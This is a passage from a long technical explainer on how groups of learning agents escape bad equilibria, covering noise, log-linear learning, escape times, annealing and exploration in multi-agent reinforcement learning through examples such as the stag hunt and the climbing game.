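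The ten stag hunters could, for instance, deviate only after a round in which they earned less than 36. They would then keep deviating at random from all-hare but never deliberately leave all-stag. The designer needs to know that 36 is attainable, or the agents will either settle for too little or never settle. The rule also has the weakness that Bilancini and Boncinelli identified. If a faulty sensor makes one agent hunt hare, the other nine earn 32 and the faulty one 27, so all ten might deviate in the next round. With a deviation rate of 1 per cent, the chance that three or more do so and end all-stag is about 1 in 9,000. Constant noise is still much worse, because the agents face this risk in every round.

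Changing what agents do when they are not deviating can also help. Bilancini and Boncinelli cite work by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which agents adopt whatever action has earned the highest average payoff instead of playing a best reply. A large enough population of such agents settles in the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The two also review models in which agents reach that equilibrium because they can choose their partners or move to another location, which lets successful stag hunters find each other.

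### Log-linear learning

Engineers often use log-linear learning, a rule whose long-run behaviour they can calculate exactly. One randomly chosen agent at a time observes what the others are doing and picks each of its actions with probability proportional to e^(βU), where *U* is the utility that action would give it. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always playing a best reply. In a potential game, the long-run share of time the group spends in each joint action is proportional to e^(βΦ), where Φ is the game's potential function.

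To see why, take two joint actions that differ only in what one agent does. While the others keep their actions fixed, that agent is e^(β × its gain) times as likely to switch from the first to the second as to switch back. Its gain equals the rise in the potential Φ. If the group spends time in each joint action in proportion to e^(βΦ), it spends less time in the first by the same factor. Switches in the two directions are then equally frequent, so the share of time spent in each joint action stays constant.

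Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Because the agents always earn the same amount, their payoff is a potential function for the game.

| β | Both choose A | Both choose B | They differ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 61.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 1.45 |
| 3 | 94.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 1.94 |

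The agents reach the better equilibrium without a controller and, unlike agents that only play best replies, do not stay in the worse one forever. This game is an easy case because A is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so the result does not show that log-linear learning avoids the problem of risk dominance.

In a two-agent stag hunt where hare pays 3, the potential is 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ. An agent gains 3 by switching to hare when the other hunts hare, but only 1 by switching to stag when the other hunts stag. Both agents hunt hare 81 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99.7 per cent at β = 3, so reducing the noise makes them play the worse equilibrium more often.

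*Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization* (Wang, Anubi and Vasconcelos, 2025) studies the same problem in a network of *N* robots that share a task of difficulty θ. A robot gets 1 − θ/*N* for working alongside a neighbour that also works, −θ/*N* for working alongside an idle one, and 0 for being idle. The robots all gain from working together whenever θ is below *N*, but the potential is highest when all of them work only if θ is at most *N*/2. When θ is between *N*/2 and *N*, log-linear learning with little noise therefore leaves the robots idle, although they would all be better off working.

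Wang and colleagues also ask how strongly to link the robots when β is fixed and each link carries a penalty. If any pair may be linked, one of the best designs gives every link the same strength, which falls as β rises. Stronger links scale up the payoffs, which affects the robots' choices in the same way as raising β, so the designer can compensate for noisier robots by linking them more strongly.

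### Changing what the agents want

A designer can also change the payoffs the rule uses. If each of the two stag hunters acts on their combined payoff instead of its own, both value all-stag at 8, all-hare at 6 and a mismatch at 3. The combined payoff is then the potential, so log-linear learning favours the outcome that is best for the group, with no change in the amount of randomness. At β = 1, the two hunt stag together 87 per cent of the time.

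An agent can follow this rule only if it knows how its choice affects everybody else, which local information often does not reveal. Log-linear learning also assumes that agents revise one at a time, can switch to any of their actions, and know the payoffs they would have received from the actions they did not take. In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) proved that suitably modified versions still favour only the joint actions with the highest potential when agents revise at the same time, when they cannot reach every action directly, and when they know only their own actions and payoffs.

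The modifications change the outcome at realistic noise levels. If both agents in the A and B game revise in every round at β = 3, with the rule otherwise unchanged, they both choose A about 90 per cent of the time instead of 95. They make different choices about 9 per cent of the time instead of 0.5, because after a mismatch both tend to switch at once, like the people in the corridor.

### A rule that works beyond potential games

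In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) wanted a rule for systems in which nobody can work out such payoffs. Their example is a wind farm. A turbine that takes more energy from the wind leaves less for others, but engineers do not understand the airflow well enough to say how much. Each turbine can measure only its own output and has no suitable way to tell the others what it is doing.

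Under their rule, each agent remembers an action, the payoff it last got from that action, and whether it is content. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

1. A content agent repeats its action, except that with a very small probability ε^c it tries another one. The constant *c* is larger than the number of agents.
2. A discontent agent picks any of its actions at random.
3. If a content agent repeats its action and gets the same payoff as before, it stays content.
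4. In all other cases, the agent remembers its new action and payoff. It is content with these with probability ε^(1−u), where *u* is the new payoff, and discontent otherwise.

High payoffs therefore make an agent more likely to settle. When one agent experiments, it changes the payoffs of others, which usually makes them discontent too, and soon every agent is choosing at random. The group settles again only when all the agents become content with the same joint action. The probability of this is of the order of ε raised to the sum of 1 − *u* over all agents, so joint actions with a higher total payoff are easier to settle into. All settled joint actions are about equally easy to disturb, since one experiment is enough. As ε shrinks, the group spends nearly all its time in the joint action with the highest total payoff.

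The pattern the agents settle on does not have to be an equilibrium. In Marden and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 1/2 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2/3 and its partner nothing. Best replies always lead to mutual defection, as they led the soldiers at Delium to run. Under the new rule, the shortfalls add up to 1 for mutual cooperation and 4/3 for every other combination. With ε = 0.001, the agents settle on cooperation about ten times as often as on mutual defection, which is possible because they do not play best replies. An agent that tries defecting and earns more will probably still become discontent, and its partner almost certainly will. This makes the rule suitable for machines under one designer, but self-interested agents would have reason to abandon it.

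The guarantee also requires every group of agents to be affected by the rest. Suppose the first of two agents earns 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever the second does. The second earns 1/4 if both choose A, 3/4 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The total is highest when both choose B, yet both choosing A is stochastically stable. The second agent's discontent cannot affect the first, so the first can settle on A, which earns it more. A turbine at the front of a wind farm may be in a similar position if the turbines behind it don't affect the wind it receives.

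### How bad can a stochastically stable outcome be?

Computer scientists measure the damage done by self-interest with the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. In *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, Chung, Ligett and colleagues (2008) replace the worst equilibrium in this comparison with the worst stochastically stable state. They apply this to people who each choose a machine for a computing job. A job may take longer on one machine than on another, and all the jobs on a machine finish together after the sum of their running times. The outcome for the group is measured by the time at which the last machine finishes, with earlier being better.

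The ordinary price of anarchy has no upper limit here, even with two jobs and two machines. Suppose each job takes one hour on its own best machine and 100 hours on the other. If both jobs are on the wrong machines, neither owner moves, because moving alone would mean waiting 101 hours instead of 100. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes this equilibrium worse, without limit.

Instead of playing best replies, each agent in Chung and colleagues' model looks back at a random sample of recent rounds and repeats the action that did best in them, apart from occasional mistakes. If both owners choose the right machines by mistake in the same round, each can remember the one-hour wait and return to that machine, so two mistakes are enough to escape the bad equilibrium. Undoing the improvement would take mistakes that spoil every round in one owner's sample, so with samples of more than two rounds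 the bad equilibrium is not stochastically stable. By the same argument, two stag hunters using this rule would settle on stag even if the payoff from hare were 3, whereas best replies with the same kind of noise would lead them to hare.

With two jobs and two machines, Chung and colleagues prove that the price of stochastic anarchy is 2. For any number of jobs and machines, they prove that it has a finite limit that depends only on those two numbers, however badly suited some machines are to some jobs. Noise therefore rules out arbitrarily bad outcomes under this rule, but with *m* machines a stochastically stable state can still have a cost about *m* times the minimum, and sometimes slightly more. For four jobs and four machines, the worst example they give has a cost almost 5 times the minimum, while the limit they prove is about 37,000 times. They conjecture that the true price grows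 only in proportion to the number of machines.

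## How long does escape take, and should the noise fade?

Stochastic stability describes where a group spends its time in the long run, which may be longer than anybody can wait. Suppose each of the ten stag hunters deviates independently with probability 0.05 in every round, hunting hare has a payoff of 3, and a round takes one second. A group that hunts stag switches to hare when three or more deviate together, which happens about once in 87 rounds, or after about a minute and a half on average. Switching back requires eight or more to deviate together, which happens about once in 600 million rounds, or about once in 20 years.

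If the payoff for hare is 1, these figures swap, and noise helps the group leave all-hare, as a designer would want. But this works only because the group is small. The table shows how long larger groups take to leave all-hare if each agent still plays all the others.

| Agents | Deviations needed in one round | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 87 rounds |
| 50 | 13 | 1.3 million rounds |
| 100 | 25 | 55 billion rounds |

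The waits grow so fast because the probabilities of independent deviations multiply. In the group of ten, requiring four agents to deviate together instead of three makes the wait 11 times as long, and requiring eight instead of seven makes it 51 times as long. A larger group offers more ways to pick the deviators, but this offsets only part of the increase.

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish the long run, in which a group first settles into an equilibrium, from the "ultralong run", by which time random shocks have made the group's starting point irrelevant.

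### Less noise means a longer wait

The table shows how long the two agents from the earlier example take to move from both choosing B to both choosing A under log-linear learning, where a higher β means less noise. Each agent earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ.

| β | Long-run share of time on both-A | Average revisions to get there from both-B |
|---|---|---|
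| 1 | 61.0% | 9 |
| 3 | 94.8% | 43 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 300 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 44,000 |

Reducing the noise makes the good state more dominant but harder to reach. An agent that revises its choice while the other agent plays B must give up a payoff of 1 to try A, and does so with probability 1/(1 + e^β).

*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) proves a general version of this for potential games. It studies the mixing time, which is the number of revisions after which the probability of each joint action is close to its long-run value, wherever the group started. When β is large, the mixing time grows roughly as e^(βζ), where ζ is the height of the largest barrier between any two joint actions. A route between two joint actions changes one agent's action at a time, and the potential may fall along the way. The height of the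 barrier is how far the potential falls below the lower of the two joint actions' potentials, on the route where this fall is smallest.

For the two agents above, ζ is 1. For the ten stag hunters with a hare payoff of 1, each pair adds 3 to the potential if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. The potential is 45 when all ten hunt hare, falls to 30 when three have switched to stag, and then rises as more switch. The barrier is therefore 15, and raising β from 1 to 2 multiplies the wait by about e^15, or 3.3 million.

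At the other extreme, if β is small enough, *n* agents reach their long-run distribution in only about *n* log *n* revisions, roughly enough for each of them to have had a turn. But with β that small they choose almost at random, so the distribution is of little use.

Delay can also occur without barriers. Suppose every agent loses 1 unless all of them choose action 0. Action 0 is never worse than the alternative, but it is better only when everyone else has chosen 0. Auletta and colleagues show that the mixing time in such games has an upper bound that does not depend on β but grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 20 agents and two actions, the group wanders among about a million joint actions, and mixing takes at least 260,000 revisions when β is large.

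### What happens in the meantime

If mixing takes too long, the long-run distribution does not predict what a group will do in the time available. In *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011) look for distributions that do predict this. They call a probability distribution over joint actions metastable if a group that starts from it stays close to it for a long time before eventually leaving.

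In the A and B game at β = 10, two agents who start on B have about a 1 per cent chance of leaving it within 220 revisions. If they start with different actions, they reach both-A or both-B within a few revisions, with almost equal probability, although in the long run both-A is 22,000 times as common as both-B. Over any realistic period, the starting point and the first few moves determine the outcome.

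Auletta and colleagues find the same in larger groups. When every agent plays every other and the two actions are equally good, agreement on either action can last for a time that grows faster than any power of the number of agents. On a ring, where each agent plays its two neighbours, the group reaches agreement fairly quickly, and the probability that it agrees on a given action is close to the share of agents who started with it.

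### Fewer neighbours

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argued that history largely decides the outcome in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, whereas random deviations may decide it when agents interact with only a few neighbours. For example, suppose 100 agents play the stag hunt in a ring, and hunting hare earns 1 per partner. An agent with one stag-hunting neighbour earns 4 from stag and 2 from hare, so one such neighbour is enough to make it choose stag. Two adjacent agents who deviate to stag together therefore keep each other hunting stag, and the agents on either side join them in the next round.

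In a ring of 100 agents with a deviation rate of 5 per cent, some pair of neighbours deviates together about once every five rounds, and the rest of the ring follows within about 50 more rounds. When the same 100 agents all play each other, escape takes 55 billion rounds.

If hare yields 3, however, this speed harms the group. An agent with one neighbour of each kind now gets 6 from hare and 4 from stag, so two adjacent deviators can switch the whole ring to hare in about a minute. The fully connected group would keep hunting stag for 55 billion rounds. Local interaction speeds up the move to the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not that equilibrium is the better one.

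Once some agents use the risk-dominant action, the group may coordinate on it without further deviations. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, showed that when agents interact only locally, randomising the order in which they play best replies can be enough. But if no agent uses the action yet, none will adopt it by playing best replies, whatever the order.

### The shape of the network

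Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, show that agents with few neighbours do not always escape quickly. They calculate how long log-linear learning takes to bring a whole network to the risk-dominant action. When there is little noise, this time grows as e^(2βΓ), where Γ depends on the shape of the network and on how strongly the payoffs favour the new action.

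We can estimate Γ by imagining the agents converting to the new action one at a time. The value at each stage is the number of links between converted and unconverted agents, minus an allowance for the new action's advantage among those already converted. The barrier is the maximum value reached when the agents convert in the order that keeps this maximum as low as possible. Γ is the barrier for whichever part of the network is slowest to convert.

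On a grid, a compact block of converted agents has few outside links for its size. Suppose an agent switches once two of its four neighbours have done so. A rectangular block then stops growing, because each agent just outside it has only one converted neighbour. But if one of these agents switches by mistake, the agents beside it have two, and the row fills in. Blocks above a certain size tend to grow this way. That size does not depend on the size of the grid, so Γ stays bounded as the grid grows.

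A network with random links has no compact blocks, because any large set of agents has many links to the rest. Unless the new action has a large advantage, the time to escape grows exponentially with the number of agents, even if each agent has only a few neighbours. Adding enough long-distance links to a grid has the same effect. Shortcuts that speed up messages can therefore make it much harder for a group to leave a bad equilibrium.

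### Noise that is not small

The waits above are long partly because deviations are rare. Suppose a very large population plays the A and B game, with a share *x* of agents on A, and each agent earns its average payoff against the rest. A revising agent then picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(3*x* − 1))). At β = 5, a population that starts on B settles with less than 1 per cent of agents on A. It can leave that state only if many agents happen to pick A at around the same time, which is very unlikely.

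At β = 3, the first few deviators make A attractive enough for a few more agents to try it, and the share of agents on A keeps rising. It reaches 90 per cent after about 18 revisions per agent and eventually levels off at 99.7 per cent. These figures do not depend on the size of the population. The behaviour changes at a β of about 3.1, below which the population has no resting point near B.

The economists Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young proved in 2013 that waiting times can stay bounded however large a well-mixed population becomes, provided the noise and the payoff advantage are large enough. The noise need not be extreme; at β = 3, an agent surrounded by others on B tries A about 5 per cent of the time. As on the ring, though, the noise favours the risk-dominant action.

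Binmore and Samuelson shorten the wait by making learning noisy. Their agents sometimes abandon an action after a disappointing payoff, and then usually copy another agent. Once one agent tries a new action by mistake, others may copy it even when it is not yet a best reply. As the probability ε of such a mistake falls, the wait in a population of fixed size grows only in proportion to 1/ε, whereas with best replies it grows as 1/ε^k if *k* agents have to deviate together. Under some conditions, these agents also settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium when best-reply agents would settle on the risk-dominant one.

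### A guaranteed deadline

*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves the first upper bound on the time log-linear learning needs in any potential game. The bound assumes *N* agents with *A* actions each, where *A* is at least 4, and a potential between 0 and 1. The expected potential is guaranteed to be close to its maximum after *N*²*A*⁵e^(4β) revisions, ignoring a constant and some logarithms.

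But β must be large for the long-run distribution to favour the best joint action among all *A*^N possibilities. The required β grows in proportion to *N*, and the time grows exponentially with *N*. The time also depends on the best joint action's lead over the next best. With ten agents, four actions and a lead of 0.1, getting within 0.1 of the maximum requires a β of about 175, and the guarantee takes effect after about 10^310 revisions. A planner who could try all the joint actions would need about a million rounds.

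This is an upper limit, and log-linear learning may be far quicker in practice. Maddux and colleagues suggest that the limit may be loose, because they get almost the same one when agents compare their current action with only one random alternative. If agents are interchangeable, so that only the number choosing each action matters, the limit grows as a power of *N*. In general, however, Maddux and colleagues argue that exponential growth is unavoidable, because finding the best joint action can require solving optimisation problems that have no known fast method.

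### Unreliable links

Log-linear learning assumes that agents see their neighbours' actions correctly. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies what happens when messages about these actions may flip or go missing. If agents average over enough messages before choosing, they behave exactly as they would with perfect links and a lower β. For example, flipping 10 per cent of messages has the same effect as lowering β by a fifth. A designer can compensate by raising β.

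Agents that act on a single message from each neighbour do worse when β is high, because they are more likely to follow a misleading message. For example, an agent on a ring might have two neighbours who both choose 1, with 10 per cent of messages flipped. At β = 2, it picks the wrong action about 4 per cent of the time if it averages many messages from each neighbour, and about 11 per cent if it acts on one from each. In simulations with 100 agents, Akyol and Vasconcelos found that averaging five to ten messages per neighbour gave most of the benefit.

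Their results describe long-run behaviour in a game where agreement on 0 is as good as agreement on 1, so they do not measure escape from a worse equilibrium. But since escape time depends so strongly on β, unreliable links should shorten it when agents average, while making agreement afterwards less reliable.

### Letting the noise fade

Noise that fades over time seems to allow both a quick escape and a stable result. In simulated annealing, which Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi introduced in 1983, the search accepts a change that makes things worse by *d* with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature *T* falls over time. Log-linear learning can reduce its noise in the same way if every agent raises its β, which corresponds to 1/*T*.

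Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 how slowly the temperature has to fall. With a temperature of *c*/log(1 + *k*) at step *k*, the probability that the search reaches the best state approaches 1 if and only if *c* is at least the depth of the deepest trap, meaning the climb needed to get out of it.

The reason is that the chance of escaping a trap of depth *d* at step *k* is roughly (1 + *k*)^(−d/c). If *c* equals *d*, this is 1/(1 + *k*), and the sum of these chances over all steps is infinite, so the search always has further chances to escape. If *c* is half of *d*, the chance is 1/(1 + *k*)², and the chances after step 100 add up to only about 1 per cent, so a search still in the trap by then will probably never leave.

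A schedule that meets Hajek's condition is usually too slow to use. For the ten stag hunters with a barrier of 15, β would reach 1 after 3.3 million revisions and 2 after about 10 trillion. Maddux and colleagues cite work by Tatiana Tatarenko on how fast log-linear learning converges when β changes over time, but that rate is also asymptotic and does not bound the time needed.

Engineers therefore commonly lower the temperature by a fixed percentage at each step and give up the guarantee. If the two agents in the A and B game start on B at β = 1 and the temperature falls by 10 per cent per revision, they end up stuck on B about 42 per cent of the time. Slower cooling reduces this risk, but no fixed percentage removes it. A programmer who anneals on one computer can run the search several times and keep the best result, but a decentralised group can do this only if somebody compares the runs.

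### When the environment changes

A cooling schedule also relies on the best joint action staying the same. If it changes, the system adapts more slowly the longer it has been running. Suppose the two agents follow Hajek's schedule with *c* = 1 and have settled on A, and after a million revisions the payoffs of A and B swap. The chance that either agent leaves A at the next revision is about one in a million, and the chance that neither has moved by the two-millionth revision is about one half.

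The agents could restart the schedule when their payoffs drop, but they would need to distinguish a real change from a neighbour's random deviation. With constant noise they don't have to detect changes, but they continue to lose payoff to deviations when nothing has changed. If the payoffs swap every 1,000 revisions, the agents earn roughly 1.45 each per round at β = 1, 1.9 at β = 3 and 1.7 at β = 5. At β = 1 they deviate too often, and at β = 5 they spend nearly a third of their time on the action that was better before the swap.

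## Is this the same thing as exploration in reinforcement learning?

A group that leaves a bad equilibrium by random deviation accepts a loss now for a chance of something better later. A reinforcement learner does the same when it explores by trying an option that appears worse, and the formulas are often the same. But the analogy weakens when several agents learn at once, because each agent's exploration changes the payoffs the others are trying to learn.

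### One agent and two slot machines

Suppose a gambler chooses between two slot machines. Machine A pays one coin on 50 per cent of plays and machine B on 60 per cent, but she does not know this. She tries each machine once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far. If A pays on the first try and B does not, which happens one time in five, she never plays B again, because A's average always stays above B's average of zero. To avoid this, she has to explore (sometimes play the machine that looks worse) as well as exploit (play the one that looks better).

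Under the epsilon-greedy rule, an agent picks at random among all its options with probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated payoff. With ε at 0.1, the gambler plays the worse-looking machine 5 per cent of the time. Once she has correctly identified B as the better machine, this costs her only 0.005 coins per play. Programmers often start ε at 1 and lower it as the agent learns.

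Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann exploration, depends on how much the estimated payoffs differ. The agent picks each option with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where *Q* is the option's estimated payoff and *T* is a temperature. With accurate estimates of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, the gambler plays B 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 99 per cent at 0.02. Log-linear learning uses the same formula with β in place of 1/*T*, but its agents use payoffs they already know.

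The gambler can update her estimates by Q-learning, which moves *Q* a fraction of the way towards each new payoff. Claus and Boutilier (1998) point out in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* that a single agent's estimates converge to the true values however it explores, provided that it keeps trying every action and the fraction shrinks slowly enough. The machines' payoffs don't depend on what the gambler does, but another learning agent's behaviour is less predictable.

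### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier illustrate the difference with their climbing game. One agent chooses a row of the table, the other chooses a column at the same time, and both receive the payoff where they meet.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While the column agent explores uniformly at random, the row agent's three actions earn average rewards of −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. While the row agent explores uniformly at random, the column agent's actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average. Both agents therefore learn to prefer their third action, and when both choose it they receive 5, the lowest reward on the diagonal.

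The learners in Claus and Boutilier's simulation used softmax with a falling temperature, and they began at this outcome. As exploration faded, the row agent found that row 2 gave a reward of 6 against column 3. The column agent then found that column 2 gave 7 against row 2. Both agents stayed at this equilibrium and never reached the reward of 11.

How far they climb depends on how much they explore, because each agent's random actions can make a safer action the other's best response. Suppose both agents are epsilon-greedy and know each action's average payoff accurately. If ε is above 0.12, they stay with their third actions. If it is between about 0.08 and 0.12, the row agent moves to row 2 but the column agent stays at column 3, because in column 2 it would lose 30 whenever the row agent randomly picked row 1. They reach 7 only if ε is below about 0.08.

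Reaching 11 from there requires both agents to deviate together. With ε at 0.06, each picks its first action in 2 per cent of rounds, so both do so in about one round in 2,500. When the row agent plays row 1, it loses 30 about 48 times for every time it earns 11. Unlike a gambler who finds a better slot machine, the row agent cannot return to 11 on its own. If the column agent plays only columns 1 and 2, it must choose column 1 more than 73 per cent of the time for row 1 to be the best reply.

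Knowing the payoffs does not solve this either. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which see what their partner does and learn a separate value for each combination of actions. These agents can know that a payoff of 11 is available, but they still choose by average payoff, weighted by how often their partner has used each action. They therefore get stuck in much the same way as agents that ignore their partner, whereas a gambler who knew the true odds would have no reason to explore.

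The agents lack assurance about each other. In one run of the climbing game in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), each agent's policy was a short program conditioned on the other agent's policy. Both programs committed to the first action without making any random choices, and earned a payoff of 11.

### Relative overgeneralisation

Researchers call this failure relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges each action by its average reward across its partner's behaviour, so an action that is tolerable with any partner looks better than one that is excellent with the right partner. This is closely related to the tendency to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium in the stag hunt. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the connection explicit. Independent learners that never stop exploring select the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's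 mistakes. In the paper's example, that equilibrium is worth 3, although another is worth 4. More data, a larger network or a better learning rate will not lead them to the better equilibrium.

The size of the penalty for a mismatch matters a great deal. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, the agents earn 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, 2 if both choose their second, a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner exploring uniformly, the second action has the highest average payoff once the penalty is worse than −8, because it is never penalised. In batches of 100 trials, the agents became less likely to reach 10 as the penalty grew, and with a penalty of −100 they almost always settled for 2.

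Other learning methods have the same weakness. Policy-gradient learners directly adjust the probabilities of their actions in whatever direction raises the reward. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) constructs a two-agent task in which such learners converge to the worse of two joint policies if they start close enough to it. Recent papers such as *QSIM* (2026) still use the climbing game as a test.

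### When a little more exploration tips the system

The steps at 0.12 and 0.08 in the climbing game show that a small change in exploration can change which outcome the agents settle on. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies such changes in a smooth version of Q-learning. At a resting point of this process, each agent's choice probabilities are a softmax response to the others', with the exploration rate as the temperature. As the exploration rate rises, a resting point can merge with an unstable neighbour and vanish. Agents that were there must move to another resting point, which may be far away.

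One of their examples is a stag hunt in which two agents earn 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns nothing and the hare hunter earns 2. The table follows two agents that start by hunting stag, as their exploration rate is slowly raised and then lowered.

| Exploration rate | Share of choices that are stag |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99% |
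| 0.30 | 95% |
| 0.36 | 85% |
| 0.37 | 2% |
| back to 0.30 | 0.7% |
| back to 0.20 | 0.06% |

At an exploration rate of 0.36, each agent still hunts stag often enough to make stag worthwhile for the other, but at 0.37 it does not. Each further switch to hare then gives the other agent more reason to switch. Lowering the rate does not return them to stag, because each now responds to a partner that hunts hare. A much higher rate would bring the share of stag close to one half but never above it, so the agents would settle on hare again as exploration faded. Leonardos and Piliouras show that enough exploration by one agent can make both switch.

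The same process helps in a game where the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one. It freed the large population in the A and B game once β fell below about 3.1. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any factor, however large, there is a game in which a period of exploration multiplies the agents' eventual payoffs by at least that factor, and another in which it divides them by at least as much.

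The change is not always permanent. When two agents want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria, they may return to the old one or stay at the new one, depending on when and how strongly each explores. In a larger example, Leonardos and Piliouras gave two agents ten actions each, with random payoffs, and started them from 100 different points. After exploration rose and fell once, all 100 runs ended at the same outcome, which in this case was the best one. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends this work to games in which actions also change the environment, and reports that exploration can promote cooperation in them.

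### Optimism and leniency

One way to avoid the relative overgeneralisation that averaging causes is to use an optimistic learner, which rates each action by the best payoff it has ever produced, as though its partner would always make the matching choice. In the climbing game, such a learner rates its three actions 11, 7 and 5, so both agents choose their first action.

A lenient learner does a milder version of this. It ignores many low payoffs early in learning, when its partner's choices are mostly random, and fewer later. For example, it might collect several payoffs from an action and learn only from the highest. The table shows the average value the row agent would learn this way when its partner picks actions uniformly at random.

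| | All payoffs | Best of two | Best of three | Best ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −6.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11 |
| Row 2 | −5.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |

When agents judge each action by the best of three tries, the row agent already prefers row 1 and the column agent prefers column 1. But leniency has to come early, because if the column agent has settled on column 2 and picks each other column in only 2 per cent of rounds, all three tries of row 1 will give −30 about 88 per cent of the time.

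Hysteretic learners reach a similar result by adjusting their estimates more after a good surprise than after a disappointment. If they react a tenth as strongly to disappointments, their estimates for the three rows settle at about 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2. All of these methods change what agents infer from the randomness already present, without adding any more.

Recent work applies optimism to more complex learners. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests it on a grid where the best location is more sensitive to a partner's deviations than a worse one. Ordinary learners mostly ended up at the worse location, while optimistic updates moved them towards the best. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism to choose exploratory actions. Two standard methods, QMIX and VDN, found the best joint action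 in the easiest of three payoff tables but not in the two with greater penalties for miscoordination. With optimistic exploration, they found it in all three.

Optimism has two weaknesses. When payoffs are themselves random, an optimistic agent may mistake a lucky payoff for evidence that an action is good. Optimism also doesn't help agents settle on the same outcome when several tie for best. In Claus and Boutilier's game with two outcomes worth 10, purely optimistic agents did poorly with a penalty of −10, because they rated their first and third actions equally and could not agree on one. Agents reached 10 every time when they either weighted the best payoff by the estimated chance that the partner would match it or averaged the optimistic value with the ordinary one.

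### Exploring together

Another remedy is to make the agents deviate at the same time. When *N* agents explore independently and each has *m* actions, the probability that they play a particular joint action that none of them currently favours is (ε/*m*)^N. For ε = 0.1 and three actions, this happens on average once in 900 rounds with two agents and once in 24 million with five.

*Kant-Q* (2026) removes this factor with shared randomness. Its agents learn what happens when everybody takes the same action. They agree on a random seed before play, so they draw the same exploratory action at every step without exchanging messages. In the climbing game, two such agents would receive only the rewards 11, 7 and 5 while exploring. The method suits games in which matching is best, but in the XOR game it would never find a rewarding combination. Because the agents choose every action at random while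 exploring, they also have to switch to their best actions at an agreed time.

Many tasks require a sequence of joint actions. If two agents must each make ten correct choices in a row between two actions, independent coin tosses succeed about once in a million episodes. In *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), teams commit to one way of exploring for an entire episode. The team draws a value from a learned distribution at the start, and every agent's ratings of its actions depend on that value throughout. If one of 16 possible values produces the right sequence, a team that draws each value with equal probability will find it about once in 16 episodes.

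All 16 values of the shared draw might lead to the same behaviour, so MAVEN trains the agents to behave differently for each value by rewarding them when another network can predict the value from their behaviour. It also learns to draw the more successful values more often. In one StarCraft task, performance fell when Mahajan and colleagues removed both features.

Mahajan and colleagues developed MAVEN to overcome a flaw in QMIX, which trains agents together but lets each act on its own ratings of its actions. QMIX assumes that an agent's ranking of its actions does not depend on what the others do, but in the climbing game it does. For a family of games that violate this assumption, they proved a lower limit on QMIX's probability of failure that increases with the exploration rate, so more independent exploration can make QMIX more likely to fail.

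In a ten-step game with a best possible total of 13, the median QMIX team stayed at 10 across 20 runs, while the median MAVEN team reached 13. MAVEN also did substantially better than QMIX on two of the hardest StarCraft maps and about the same on easier ones. On another map, a short route to the enemy closed halfway through training. QMIX never recovered, while MAVEN soon switched to a longer route that it had already associated with one of the shared values.

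### Independent and coordinated exploration compared

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that coordinated exploration matters most when no agent can make progress alone. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) simulated rovers that earn a reward only if several of them observe the same target at once. If each of six rovers independently spent a tenth of its time near the target, all six would be there together a millionth of the time.

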